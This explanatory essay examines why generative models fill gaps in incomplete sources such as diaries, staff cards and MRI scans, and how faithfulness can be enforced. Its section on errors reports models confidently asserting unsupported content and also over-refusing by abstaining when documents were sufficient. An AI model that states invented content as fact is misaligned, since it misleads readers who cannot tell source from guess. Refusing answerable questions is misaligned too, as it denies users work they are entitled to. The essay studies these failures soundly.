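# Why generative models fill gaps, and how to hold them to incomplete sources

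## What a gap is and what a generative model does with one

Generative models are programs that produce text, images or sound after training on very large collections of examples. People often give them incomplete material, such as a scan with a torn corner, a recording with a dropout, a half-remembered account or a case file with pages held back. The models tend to supply what is missing, frequently without any sign that they have done so. Researchers disagree about why this happens and what to do about it.

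Suppose a woman keeps a diary from Monday to Friday, and all her entries survive except Thursday's. A relative gives the diary to a language model, which is a generative model for text, and asks for a summary of the week. The summary includes the sentence "On Thursday she went to work", stated as confidently as the rest. This may well be right, but nothing in the diary supports it, and the relative, who reads only the summary, cannot tell that Thursday's entry is missing.

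The diary here is the *source*, the material a model has to work from. Thursday is a *gap*, something missing from the source. *Gap-filling* means producing specific content for a gap without support from the source.

### Four kinds of gap

A gap can arise because a record was lost, never made, withheld or erased. The private journal of Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* as Lewis Carroll, has examples of all four kinds. He kept it in thirteen numbered volumes. Four volumes have disappeared, and the Lewis Carroll Society's *the missing pages* lists ten pages missing from the surviving nine.

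According to the family, the four missing volumes were lost through carelessness. A *lost* passage once had definite content, and other documents may preserve some of it. Dodgson's first biographer, Stuart Dodgson Collingwood, quoted in 1898 from all thirteen volumes, including those four. Dodgson's own index to the second volume lists a "Visit to Whitburn" on a page that is now gone. The sensible response to a loss is to look for such traces, and a careful reconstruction doesn't obviously wrong anyone.

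Two of the ten missing pages may never have existed. Dodgson numbered his pages by hand and sometimes skipped a number. Where a passage was *never recorded*, there is no text to restore. Something happened on the day, of course, but a model that composes an "entry" for it has restored nothing and has made a new document. The accurate response is that no entry exists. (Historians speak of archival silence where such absences reflect who had the power to record and preserve.)

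*Withheld* material exists, but somebody keeps it from the reader. In 1953 Dodgson's nieces commissioned an edition that printed about two-thirds of his surviving journal. According to the Lewis Carroll Society's *Extended Introduction*, the edition left out some references to his colleagues and many of his notes on mathematics and logic. Readers had to wait for the complete edition, which the Society published between 1993 and 2005. When a passage is withheld, it helps to tell the reader who holds it. Guessing at withheld text can do more harm than guessing at lost text. If the hidden words are a patient's name, a correct guess reveals who the patient is, and a wrong one attaches the file to somebody else.

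A gap can also be an *erasure*, where someone has removed text. Dodgson removed a page from his journal for June 1885 and wrote "June 18" at the top of the next one so the remaining text kept its date. The Society thinks other people probably cut out six other pages. A good summary reports an erasure as an event in its own right. Whether anyone should try to recover the words depends largely on who removed them, because we have reason to respect an author's second thoughts but not a censor's.

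Often nobody knows which kind of gap a source has. The Society leaves open whether the four volumes were lost by accident or because a relative wanted to suppress them. One of the missing pages covered 27 to 29 June 1863, when, according to Contrariwise's *INA IN WONDERLAND*, Dodgson's relations with Alice Liddell's family were changing. Nobody knows who cut it out. An honest report would say that the page is missing, without giving a cause.

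Professional record-keepers encode these distinctions. HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019), part of an international standard for health data, has separate codes for a value that is unknown, one that nobody asked for, one that a patient declined to give, one masked for privacy and one missing because nobody performed the test. HL7 warns that the code "masked" may itself breach confidentiality, presumably because it reveals that there is something to hide. For transcribed texts, the *&lt;gap&gt;* tag in the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI) guidelines lets an editor give a reason such as "illegible" or "inaudible", and the guidelines reserve a different tag for deliberate deletion. A model often receives only a plain blank, which doesn't indicate why the information is missing.

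### Sampling from what is likely

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines a generative model as a neural network that learns a probability distribution over data such as images, text or audio and then draws new examples from it. A distribution over texts assigns a probability to every possible text. Drawing from it, or sampling, means picking a text at random, with likelier texts picked more often.

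Language models do this one piece at a time. The pieces are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it:

p(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

The vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the passages in its training collection. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) points out that no term in this objective refers to the world, and concludes, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct."

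When a user supplies a source with a gap, the relevant quantity is

p(missing part | source)

For the diary, this assigns a probability to every possible Thursday entry, given the surviving pages. In a damaged photograph, the missing part is a patch of the picture and the source is the rest of it. In a recording, the missing part is a second of sound and the source is whatever comes before and after. The textual version is called *narrative infilling*, which *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) defines as generating a missing span that agrees with the text on both sides.

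*Critical Confabulation* (2025) describes an experiment close to a formal version of the missing Thursday. The researchers take a timeline of dated one-sentence events from the life of a historically overlooked person, mask one event, and have a model reconstruct it. They count a reconstruction as correct if it is close enough in meaning to the event they removed. They can score it this way because they still have the original. When a Thursday is really lost, we can only judge how well a proposed reconstruction fits the rest of the week, and many different reconstructions would fit.

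### The diary in numbers

Bayes' theorem shows how far a source can narrow the choice. It starts from a *prior*, which for a generative model is what the model expects from its training before it looks at the source, and ends with a *posterior*, the expectation after taking the evidence into account. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The factor P(E | H), called the likelihood, is the degree to which the hypothesis predicts the data, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayes' Theorem*.

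Suppose the diarist did one of three things on Thursday. She went to work (prior probability 70%), stayed at home ill (20%) or quarrelled with her family (10%). These figures are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with others. Suppose also that the surviving entries give no hint which she did, so the missing page is the only evidence. The table covers two explanations for the missing page, that damp destroyed it or that the diarist cut it out.

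| Thursday | Prior | Chance that damp destroys the page | Posterior (damp) | Chance that she cuts the page out | Posterior (cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went to work | 70% | 5% | 70% | 1% | 24% |
| Stayed at home ill | 20% | 5% | 20% | 1% | 7% |
| Quarrelled with her family | 10% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 69% |

Damp destroys a page whatever is written on it, so the likelihood is the same in every row and cancels out, and the posterior equals the prior. For "went to work", the posterior is 0.70 × 0.05 / 0.05 = 0.70. The diary adds nothing to the answer, and whatever a model writes about Thursday comes from its training.

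If the model does describe the day, it will usually write that she went to work. At these probabilities, about seven in ten summaries would have her at work, and a system that always takes the most likely option would have her there in all ten. Either way, the reader sees a flat statement with no sign of the 30% probability that she did something else. The recorded days are described in flat statements, so another one is the most likely continuation. The model could also write "there is no entry for Thursday", and much of the dispute among researchers concerns what makes that more likely.

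The last two columns show why the kind of gap matters to the mathematics as well as to the ethics. If the diarist tends to cut out pages about quarrels, a cut page is evidence of a quarrel. The probability of "went to work" drops from 70% to 24%, and a quarrel becomes more likely, at 69%. A model that treats the cut page as an ordinary blank will still favour "went to work". Statisticians likewise distinguish data missing for reasons unrelated to their content from data missing because of it. Yet neither the 70% nor the 69% is a record of what happened that day. The 69% rests on an assumption about the diarist's habits, and stating in a family history that there was a quarrel would be an accusation.

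Surviving entries usually carry some information about a missing one. A woman who went to work on the other four days probably went on Thursday too, so the posterior will rise above the prior. That is a reasonable inference from a pattern, but it is not an entry for Thursday.

Actual models only approximate this ideal. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that trained models come close to Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but denies that this shows they do so for every prompt. An irrelevant passage, for instance, should not change the prior. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on six language models in which, in over 60% of cases, adding a passage led them to abandon an answer they had learned in training, whether or not the passage was relevant.

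Something like the diary example has happened at book length. Heather Renze, a professional author, had chatbots draft 366 diary-style days in her voice. The documented inputs were a template, two sample days and a quotation for each date, but none of her personal records. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) compares each day's central scene with her memoirs, talks and other papers. The records corroborated 12 scenes and contradicted 19. The largest group consisted of unsupported scenes set among real people, employers and places. One entry has her working 80-hour weeks at the software company Evernote. She did work there, but the figure appears nowhere in her records. The audit covers one life, an AI system assigned nearly all the labels, and a scene missing from the records may still have taken place. Even so, the audit fairly illustrates what a model produces from its prior when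 almost every day is a gap.

### Faithfulness, truth and two opposite errors

Suppose an attendance book turns up and shows that the diarist was at her desk on Thursday. The sentence in the summary was true but *unfaithful*, because faithfulness is agreement with the source and the source had nothing about Thursday. A faithful summary can also be false, as it would be if it repeated a lie she wrote in her diary about Friday.

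In the literature, "hallucination", the usual word for invented output, sometimes means a false statement and sometimes one that is unfaithful to its source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reserves "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with the source. *FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odourless is factual but unfaithful. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) uses "factual hallucinations" for additions that are correct but that a reader could not infer from the source.

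Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, counts a true statement as an error if it is not in the source, because the reader cannot tell which sentences came from the source. This may seem harsh, since a user who only wants the answer may welcome the statement. But in the admissions and immigration advice that Mohammadi studied, a confident figure from training may be out of date, and it looks the same on the page as a current one. The standard depends on the task. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) observes that open-ended writing requires a model to invent, whereas a summary must stay faithful to its source.

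An *unsupported claim* is a statement about the matter at hand that the source does not back, whether or not it is true. It can concern a gap less obvious than a missing day. If the diarist wrote that she walks to work "most days" and the model summarizes this as "every day", it has *strengthened* the source, which also counts as an unsupported claim under Mohammadi's rules.

The alternative to gap-filling is *withholding*, also called abstention, which means leaving the gap open, either by staying silent or by stating that the source does not cover it. Mohammadi accepts both forms but still counts a hedged claim as gap-filling, as in "There is no entry for Thursday, but she probably went to work." Some would disagree, since "probably" does give the reader some information, and the case for marked reconstruction starts from roughly that idea.

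A model can also withhold too much. Suppose the relative asks what happened on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. The model makes an unsupported claim if it says what happened on Thursday, which has no entry, but it withholds needlessly if it declines to describe Friday, which has one. A system that answered every question with "the diary is incomplete" would never make an unsupported claim, but it would be useless. A fair test therefore has to report both unsupported claims as a share of what the source leaves out and needless withholding as a share of what it covers.

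Models make both errors in practice. The two models that Mohammadi tested, when not told to keep to their material, made unsupported claims on 71% and 90% of the parts the material did not cover, and they almost never withheld too much. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of models that answer from supplied documents, found that Claude Sonnet 4 abstained in about 26% of cases where the documents were sufficient. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, also report pronounced over-refusal. Which error does more harm depends on the gap and the reader. Someone trying to read a water-damaged letter may prefer a rough guess to a blank, while a court that has sealed a name will want it left blank.

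### Where the views part

There are five main views, two about why models fill gaps and three about what to do. The first is that gap-filling is built into prediction, because a system that computes p(missing part | source) can produce something for every gap. The second is that training causes it, by rewarding lucky guesses and giving no credit for admitting ignorance. The third is that clear instructions and sensible system design are enough to stop it. The fourth is that some gaps should be left unfilled, however good the guess. The fifth allows gap-filling within set limits, provided that the result is a *marked reconstruction*, visibly distinct from what survives. A person could hold several of these views at once.

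They disagree on three questions that evidence can help settle. The first is whether a model can detect that its source has run out. If it can't, an instruction to stop at that point will often fail. The second is whether a model can keep to a *deliberate omission*, which is something that an author, witness, community or court left out on purpose. This question also covers whether *unlearning* works, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Anyone who wants a deliberate omission respected needs at least one of these two methods to work. The third is whether readers keep a marked reconstruction separate from the record. The marking has failed if, a year later, the relative remembers that the diarist went to work on Thursday but has forgotten the brackets around the sentence.

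## The view that filling gaps is built into prediction

On this view, gap-filling is a result of normal training rather than a malfunction. Training pushes a model to match ordinary text, which usually includes a name, date or place where readers would expect one. A model that has learned this well will supply one too, even when its source gives no basis for it.

### One blank on a form

Suppose a museum has staff cards from a textile mill and asks a language model to complete one. The card reads "Name: Edith Marlow. Occupation: weaver. Place of birth:" and stops there. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A selection rule picks one token, the program adds it to the end of the card, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop ends when the rule picks a special token that marks the end of the text.

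The model has to produce some token at every step. That token can be a dash, a line break, the end marker or the word "unknown", but training determines how likely each of these is, just as it does for "Leeds". The table gives invented probabilities for two models, each trained on cards from a different mill. For simplicity, it treats every entry as a single step.

| Next entry | Clerks nearly always wrote a town | Clerks often wrote "unknown" |
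|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 40% | 20% |
| Bradford | 24% | 12% |
| Some other town | 32% | 16% |
| "Unknown" | 4% | 52% |

A system that always takes the likeliest entry will write "Leeds" with the first model and "unknown" with the second. A system that samples will name a town on 96% of such cards with the first model and on 48% with the second, even though "unknown" is by far the second model's likeliest single entry.

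Neither model has any information about where Edith Marlow was born. The clerks wrote "unknown" when they did not know, so the 52% reflects what the clerks didn't know, not what information the model lacks. A model might learn that "unknown" is more common on foundlings' cards, for example, but that is also a pattern in what clerks wrote.

One guess also leads to others. Once "Leeds" is on the card, the model predicts every later field as if Leeds were correct, so an address in Leeds becomes more likely for the next of kin. The model is also unlikely to retract the guess. Kalai and Vempala (2023) observe in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a continuation such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is improbable because writers rarely leave such retractions in their text.

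*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that models fill gaps because they produce one token at a time, pointing out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. A system that drew the whole card at once from the same distribution would name a town just as often. If the paper is right, models fill gaps because they are trained to match the distribution of text, however they produce their output.

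### The share of facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala proved a theorem about that attempt for arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule or pattern. Their example is a report that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain place last Tuesday. Anyone who has not seen a record of that lunch can only guess at it.

The theorem applies to models that are *calibrated*, meaning that their probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. For a text generator, Kalai and Vempala require that the statements the model produces with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in naturally occurring text. Training for predictive accuracy pushes a model towards calibration.

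A collection of ten posts about lunches might contain four that report the same lunch, three that report another, and three that each report a lunch no other post mentions. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next post will report a lunch not yet in the collection is the share of observations that have occurred exactly once, which here is 30%. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The intuition is that many one-off reports suggest many more lunches are still to come.

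A calibrated model has to reproduce this mix, so about 30% of its posts must report lunches from outside the collection. But it cannot tell which of these unseen lunches took place, and plausible lunches that nobody ate vastly outnumber the real ones, so nearly all of that 30% will be false.

In its simplest form the theorem guarantees, with a probability of at least 99%, that

invention rate ≥ M − C − 300 × (F / H) − 7 / √n

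M is the share of facts seen exactly once in training, and C is the model's miscalibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. F is the number of true facts of the relevant kind, H is the number of plausible falsehoods, and n is the number of training documents.

Ten posts are too few for this formula, because the last term alone would exceed 1. Suppose instead that there are a million posts with the same 30% share, and a million falsehoods for each truth. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is 0.30 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.29, so at least 29% of the lunches it reports will be invented. If its miscalibration is 0.10, the minimum falls to 19%. Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound cannot be made much stronger in general. They construct a calibrated model that repeats known facts most of the time, picks unseen statements at random the rest of the time, and invents at a rate no higher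 than M.

The proof assumes that every training document is true, that each contains at most one fact, and that the world does not change. These conditions make the model's task easier than it is with real collections. The most important condition is *regularity*, which in its strict form means that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala can loosen it, but they still have to rule out strong patterns. Somebody who eats the same lunch in the same place every day breaks the condition, because a model can learn the habit and guess right. The missing Thursday in the diary only partly meets the condition, because a working week has a pattern but quarrels and illnesses interrupt it.

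The theorem does not explain errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. It also does not explain invented references to books and articles, which are among the best-known failures of language models. Most publications appear in many lists and catalogues, so few are one-offs. Kalai and Vempala suspect that invented references have other causes, such as the model's limited capacity.

The theorem covers only a model writing from what it learned in training, which is a more serious limit for anyone interested in incomplete sources. When the user supplies a document, Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that the model must add to it, because a checker could compare the output with the document and remove whatever the document does not support. The theorem helps explain why a model would readily produce a birthplace for Edith Marlow, but it does not show that the birthplace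 has to end up on the card.

### Extensions, tests and rebuttals

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the original theorem to include questions from users and the answer "I don't know". They showed that a model's error rate in generating answers is at least about twice its error rate in the simpler task of sorting valid answers from invalid ones, minus some corrections. No model can learn to sort answers about arbitrary facts it hasn't seen, so it also makes errors when generating them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. With a billion training examples, the corrections other than the one for miscalibration lower that figure by only about one percentage point.

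Their version counts only questions that the training text answers, so the bound falls as "I don't know" takes up more of the training examples, and an occasional "I don't know" is not enough. The falling bound agrees with the mill cards, where more clerks writing "unknown" meant fewer invented birthplaces.

Das and Srivastava (2026) conclude in *Innovation* that bad calibration alone does not let a model avoid falsehoods. They define *innovation* as producing any statement that is absent from the training data, which is very close to gap-filling if we treat the training data as the source. They prove that, under the same assumptions about sparse and regular facts, a model that innovates will almost certainly produce falsehoods, so only a model that never goes beyond its training data is safe. If a model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false, and if it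 concentrates it on a few, it has no basis for picking the right ones.

The result depends heavily on regularity. If there is at most one truth for every million unseen statements, one of their bounds implies, with 99% confidence, that at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false. That is plausible for statements about what strangers ate for lunch, but absurd for most of what people ask language models to write. Das and Srivastava did find that novelty and error rose together when they trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. However, their judges decided only whether each output could pass as a review, which is weak evidence of whether it was true.

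Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran a closer test of the original theorem. They trained simple models on statements about films and varied the share of statements that appeared only once. As this share rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with a rate of false statements below M.

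Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating some training examples. In T5-Small, a small language model they trained on invented biographies, showing 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40%. The effect depended on the model's design. In two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, late repetition made matters worse, while early repetition reduced false statements by 8–10%. So the trade-off between calibration and invention appears in practice, and developers can reduce invention by giving up some calibration. But these models are tiny by current standards, and Miao and Kearns warn that too much repetition could harm a model's ability to generalize.

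Other theorists have derived "inevitability" in different ways, but their results are easy to overstate. One argument from the theory of computation constructs, for any model, a world in which it makes infinitely many errors. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) shows that these errors can still be very rare, and proves that good enough training data and a suitable algorithm can make their probability arbitrarily small. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that no model can satisfy four desirable properties, including truthful reporting, all at once on every query. The paper adds that this does not mean every model or every query must fail.

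*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies an abstract game in which an algorithm is given examples from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. For some collections of languages, the algorithm can succeed only if it is allowed to keep making errors, and harder collections require a higher error rate. This supports the general idea that producing new material can require tolerating errors, though the game is very different from summarizing a diary.

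Collecting more data can reduce the number of facts missing from a model's training data, but it can't supply facts that nobody recorded, such as what a diarist did on a day she didn't write about.

### The parallel with human memory

Psychologists described something similar in people long before language models. In work published in 1932, Frederic Bartlett had people read a story called "The War of the Ghosts" and retell it several times. According to *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation as a Function of Repetition*, their versions varied considerably and typically became shorter and more stereotyped. Bartlett took this as evidence that people construct a memory when they recall it, rather than replaying a recording.

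*Confabulation* is a more extreme case. Clinicians use the word for false memories that patients, often with brain damage, report in good faith. For example, a patient who has spent the week in hospital may describe a trip to the office. Some researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" for the inventions of language models, because a hallucination in medicine is a false perception, and a language model given a text perceives nothing.

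Spens and Burgess (2024) simulated the constructive account in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*. One network, representing the hippocampus, stores an event after a single exposure. It then replays stored events to train a second network, representing parts of the neocortex, which learns what such events usually look like. To recall a scene, the second network takes a fragment and reconstructs the rest from its learned expectations, or *schemas*. The schema for an office, for example, predicts desks and chairs. In an extended version, the first network stores only the surprising details separately, and the second rebuilds the predictable ones. This saves space but distorts memories towards what is typical, and the distortion grows as recall depends more on the second network.

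A follow-up, *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026), used language models, including Mistral 7B, for the second network. The system stores the gist of a story along with its most surprising passages, and the language model expands these into a full account. Its errors drifted towards its prior, matching the pattern in experimental data from people. The simulations show that a predictive system can produce human-like distortions. They do not establish that the brain works this way, and a simulation that uses a language model to represent part of the brain will naturally resemble a language model.

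The parallel explains why a competent system can also fill gaps. A system that rebuilds a scene from a few stored details needs expectations about the rest, and it will use the same expectations when a detail was never stored. The parallel also explains why the additions sound ordinary, since both the retold story and the completed card tend towards what usually happens.

The comparison with human memory breaks down when recall fails, because most people asked about a Thursday three years ago will say that they don't remember. Psychologists call the underlying judgment a *feeling of knowing*. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Asher Koriat's account, in which people infer this feeling from whatever cues come to mind rather than reading it directly from memory. The feeling can therefore be wrong, but it often stops people from making something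 up. The model that completes Edith Marlow's card is more like the confabulating patient, who also gives an answer with no sign that he lacks the memory.

Language models do have a rough counterpart. Fu and colleagues asked models whether they could answer a question correctly, then compared the replies with how well the models did, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. After the researchers taught seven models new facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but six assessed themselves less accurately. The worst affected, Qwen2.5-3B, went from 39% to 51% correct while its self-assessment score fell from 0.74 to 0.52. Further training in self-assessment raised that score to 0.79 and preserved nearly all of the new knowledge.

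This supports the view only in part. As its holders would expect, learning to predict better does not automatically improve a model's judgment about when to stay silent. But separate training can improve that judgment, so a predictive system need not lack it.

### The objection from "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues, who strengthened the theorem, also give the main argument against reading too much into it. One could build a system from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and have it reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never invent anything. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for *base models*, meaning models as they emerge from their initial training on text. Developers then adjust these models in a second stage, *post-training*, and nothing obliges them to preserve calibration. Tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 before and after this stage fit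 the picture, since the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the adjusted model was less so. (Why many errors survive post-training is a separate question, which Kalai and colleagues answer by pointing to how developers grade their models.)

The objection is even simpler for the staff card. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether the birthplace field is empty and print "not recorded", which the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out.

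People who hold this view can grant all this and still question how useful the calculator and the database are. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) treats this as a question of coverage, the number of inputs a system can answer correctly without ever inventing an answer. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) accepts that "I don't know" would prevent many supposedly inevitable errors, but still treats hallucination as a by-product of generalization, because a reasonable conclusion that goes beyond the data can be wrong.

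Training also presents a dilemma, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. A model that learns to say "I don't know" may start withholding things it does know, while a model that trains only on correct answers has to guess. Teaching a model to abstain therefore has a drawback, but that doesn't make filling gaps "inevitable".

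The drawbacks of holding a model to its source depend on the gap. For Edith Marlow's card there are almost none, since the check is easy and "not recorded" loses nothing that the card contained. The drawbacks are greater when there is no empty field for a program to find, as when a summary turns the diarist's "most days" into "every day". Catching that change means comparing the meaning of two sentences, and developers often use another language model for this, which makes errors of its own.

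## How models fill in missing parts of images and sound

A model that completes a staff card can write "unknown", but a program that restores an ordinary photograph has to give every pixel some colour, because no pixel value means "unknown". Images and sound are therefore the clearest evidence for the view that gap-filling is built into prediction. In imaging, engineers can also calculate which parts of a finished picture come from the source and which from the model.

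### What a measurement leaves open

The source of a restored image is a measurement:

y = Ax

Here x is the true image, written as a list of pixel values, y is the recorded data, and A is the process that turned the image into data. For a low-resolution photograph, A averages neighbouring pixels. For a torn photograph, it drops the pixels in the torn area. An MRI scanner records coarse and fine patterns across the whole image rather than individual pixels, and a faster scan skips some of those patterns. (Real data also contain noise, which the formula leaves out.)

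Suppose an image has only two pixels and the camera records their average, which is 5. The pixels could be (5, 5), (4, 6), (1, 9) or many other pairs, and the measurement fits them all equally well.

Any image that fits the data has a part that the measurement fixes and a part that it misses:

x = A⁺y + (I − A⁺A)x

A⁺, the *pseudoinverse* of A, turns the data into the plainest image that fits them, which here is (5, 5). The identity matrix I leaves an image unchanged, so the second term is the rest of the image. For (4, 6) the rest is (−1, 1), and for (1, 9) it is (−4, 4). Both average to zero, so neither affects the measurement. *DM4CT* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing CT scans, writes this as A(I − A⁺A) = 0 and notes that many different unmeasured parts are consistent with the same data. The set of all such parts is called the *null space* of A.

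A restoration model has to supply the unmeasured part from its prior, which is sometimes enough to get it right. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, shrank images of handwritten digits and trained a network to enlarge them again. No two digits in the collection shrank to the same small image, so each small image had only one possible original. The network's first 100 test results were almost perfect, even for 1s, 3s and 4s, which it had not seen in training. When the researchers added noise, the same small image could come from different digits, and the network began to produce convincing but wrong ones, such as a 9 in place of a 4.

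### Why a sharper picture can be less accurate

Suppose a missing pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and the rest of the picture gives no clue. A program that paints it mid-grey (0.5) is always off by 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. But the original has no grey pixels, so a viewer can see that something is wrong. A program that picks black or white at random produces pixels that look real, but half of them are off by 1, so its average squared error is 0.5, twice the error of grey.

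Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this conflict arises for every measure of error, or *distortion*, whenever the data do not fully determine the original. By *perceptual quality* they mean how closely a program's outputs, taken together, match the distribution of real images, regardless of whether each output matches its own original. A program that ignored its source and returned a random real photograph each time would have perfect perceptual quality.

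For squared error there is an exact formula, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) credits to Freirich and colleagues:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

P is the distance between the distribution of restored images and that of real ones, so P = 0 means perfect realism. D(P) is the lowest error possible at that distance, D* is the lowest error possible at any distance, and P* is the distance for the restorations that achieve D*. For the single pixel, D* is 0.25 and P* is 0.5, so perfect realism gives an error of 0.25 + 0.5² = 0.5, as before. A program can also compromise by choosing at random between dark grey (0.25) and light grey (0.75), which gives an error of about 0.31. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) proves that, at perfect perceptual quality, uncertainty is at least twice the amount inherent in the problem.

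Always choosing the most probable image does not avoid the problem. Blau and Michaeli mixed 54,000 images of handwritten digits with 5,400 blank images, added noise, and had a program pick the most probable original each time. As the noise increased, more of the results were blank. Blanks were a small share of the collection, but they were all identical, so a blank was more probable than any particular image of a digit. A viewer who saw a blank result would conclude that nothing had been written there.

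Blur can be useful because it shows viewers where detail is missing, and a model that produces realistic images removes that sign. The trade-off between realism and accuracy therefore supports the view that invention is built in, but only when a model is asked for realism and the data leave several possibilities open. A developer who cares more about accuracy can accept some blur instead.

### Invented detail in medical scans

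*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) limits the term "hallucination" to errors in which the restoration adds or greatly amplifies content that looks meaningful but does not match the true image in a way the measurement justifies. Some hallucinations are visible glitches, but others look entirely plausible and can be found only by comparing the restored image with the true one.

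Iagaru and colleagues worked out how much of this is unavoidable. They consider all the realistic images that fit a given measurement and call the greatest distance between any two of them the *diameter*. Suppose the measurement is an average of 5, and the only realistic images that fit it are (4, 6) and (1, 9). A program that always answers (4, 6) will be wrong whenever the truth is (1, 9), although its answer looks realistic and fits the data perfectly. They prove that if a program's answers are realistic, fit the data and hardly vary, then for any size up to half the diameter, there is some true image for which the program invents a detail of that size.

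The result applies to every reconstruction method, whether or not it uses a neural network. Only better data can lower the limit. The largest diameter is also an upper limit on the size of anything a program can invent, provided its answers are realistic and fit the data. Neither limit measures how often inventions occur in practice.

Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning method for faster MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artifacts. "Artifact" covers many kinds of flaw, so the 84.8% is not a rate of false lesions. In two patients, marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other scans from the same examinations showed no lesions there.

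Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration have developed a more specific test, described in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). They compare a restored scan with a full-quality version, patch by patch, and flag patches where the medium-scale detail disagrees. They count removed structures as well as added ones. The table gives their results for four MRI scans, divided into 196 patches.

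| Reconstruction | Share of scan data used | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Nearly all | 2 |
| Conventional | One third | 60 |
| Neural network | One third | 43 |
| Hand-written prior | One third | 42 |

The network did better than the conventional method on the same data but much worse than the full scan. The hand-written prior, a fixed mathematical rule about what images look like, did about as well as the network. So people were filling gaps from priors before generative models existed, though these models can make the results look more natural.

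The same team tested two networks that enlarge CT images fourfold, and the test flagged about 4–7% of patches. The network that scored better on standard measures had more flagged patches, although some may have been false alarms. One enlarged image had two loops of bowel where the reference scan had one. Another had air in fatty tissue, which a radiologist could easily take for a sign of disease.

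Standard scores miss such errors because they average over the whole image. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate that erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, roughly a 5-millimetre cube, would change the usual score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, by about 0.03 decibels. By comparison, Kc and colleagues' network scored 2.41 decibels below the full scan. Mai and colleagues also reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 that recorded both a standard score and a human reader's assessment of the same data. Their review covers what researchers measure, not how often lesions disappear in hospitals.

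*Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025) reports more reassuring results for newborns' brain scans. Readers compared restored scans with full ones and found that the model rarely removed structures and added slight ones in a small percentage of cases. However, the researchers simulated fast scans by discarding data from slow ones, and they did not test whether the additions would change a diagnosis. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* warns that hallucinations become more likely as scans skip more data.

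### Holding a model to the measurement

The most direct safeguard is *data consistency*, forcing the output to agree with the measurement. Many restoration systems use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. At each step, a network predicts the finished image. *Consecutive Posterior Fusion for Diffusive Recovery of Unobservable Image Structures* (2026) explains that one well-known method, the Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model, corrects every prediction before continuing. The method keeps the unmeasured part of the prediction and replaces the measured part with A⁺y.

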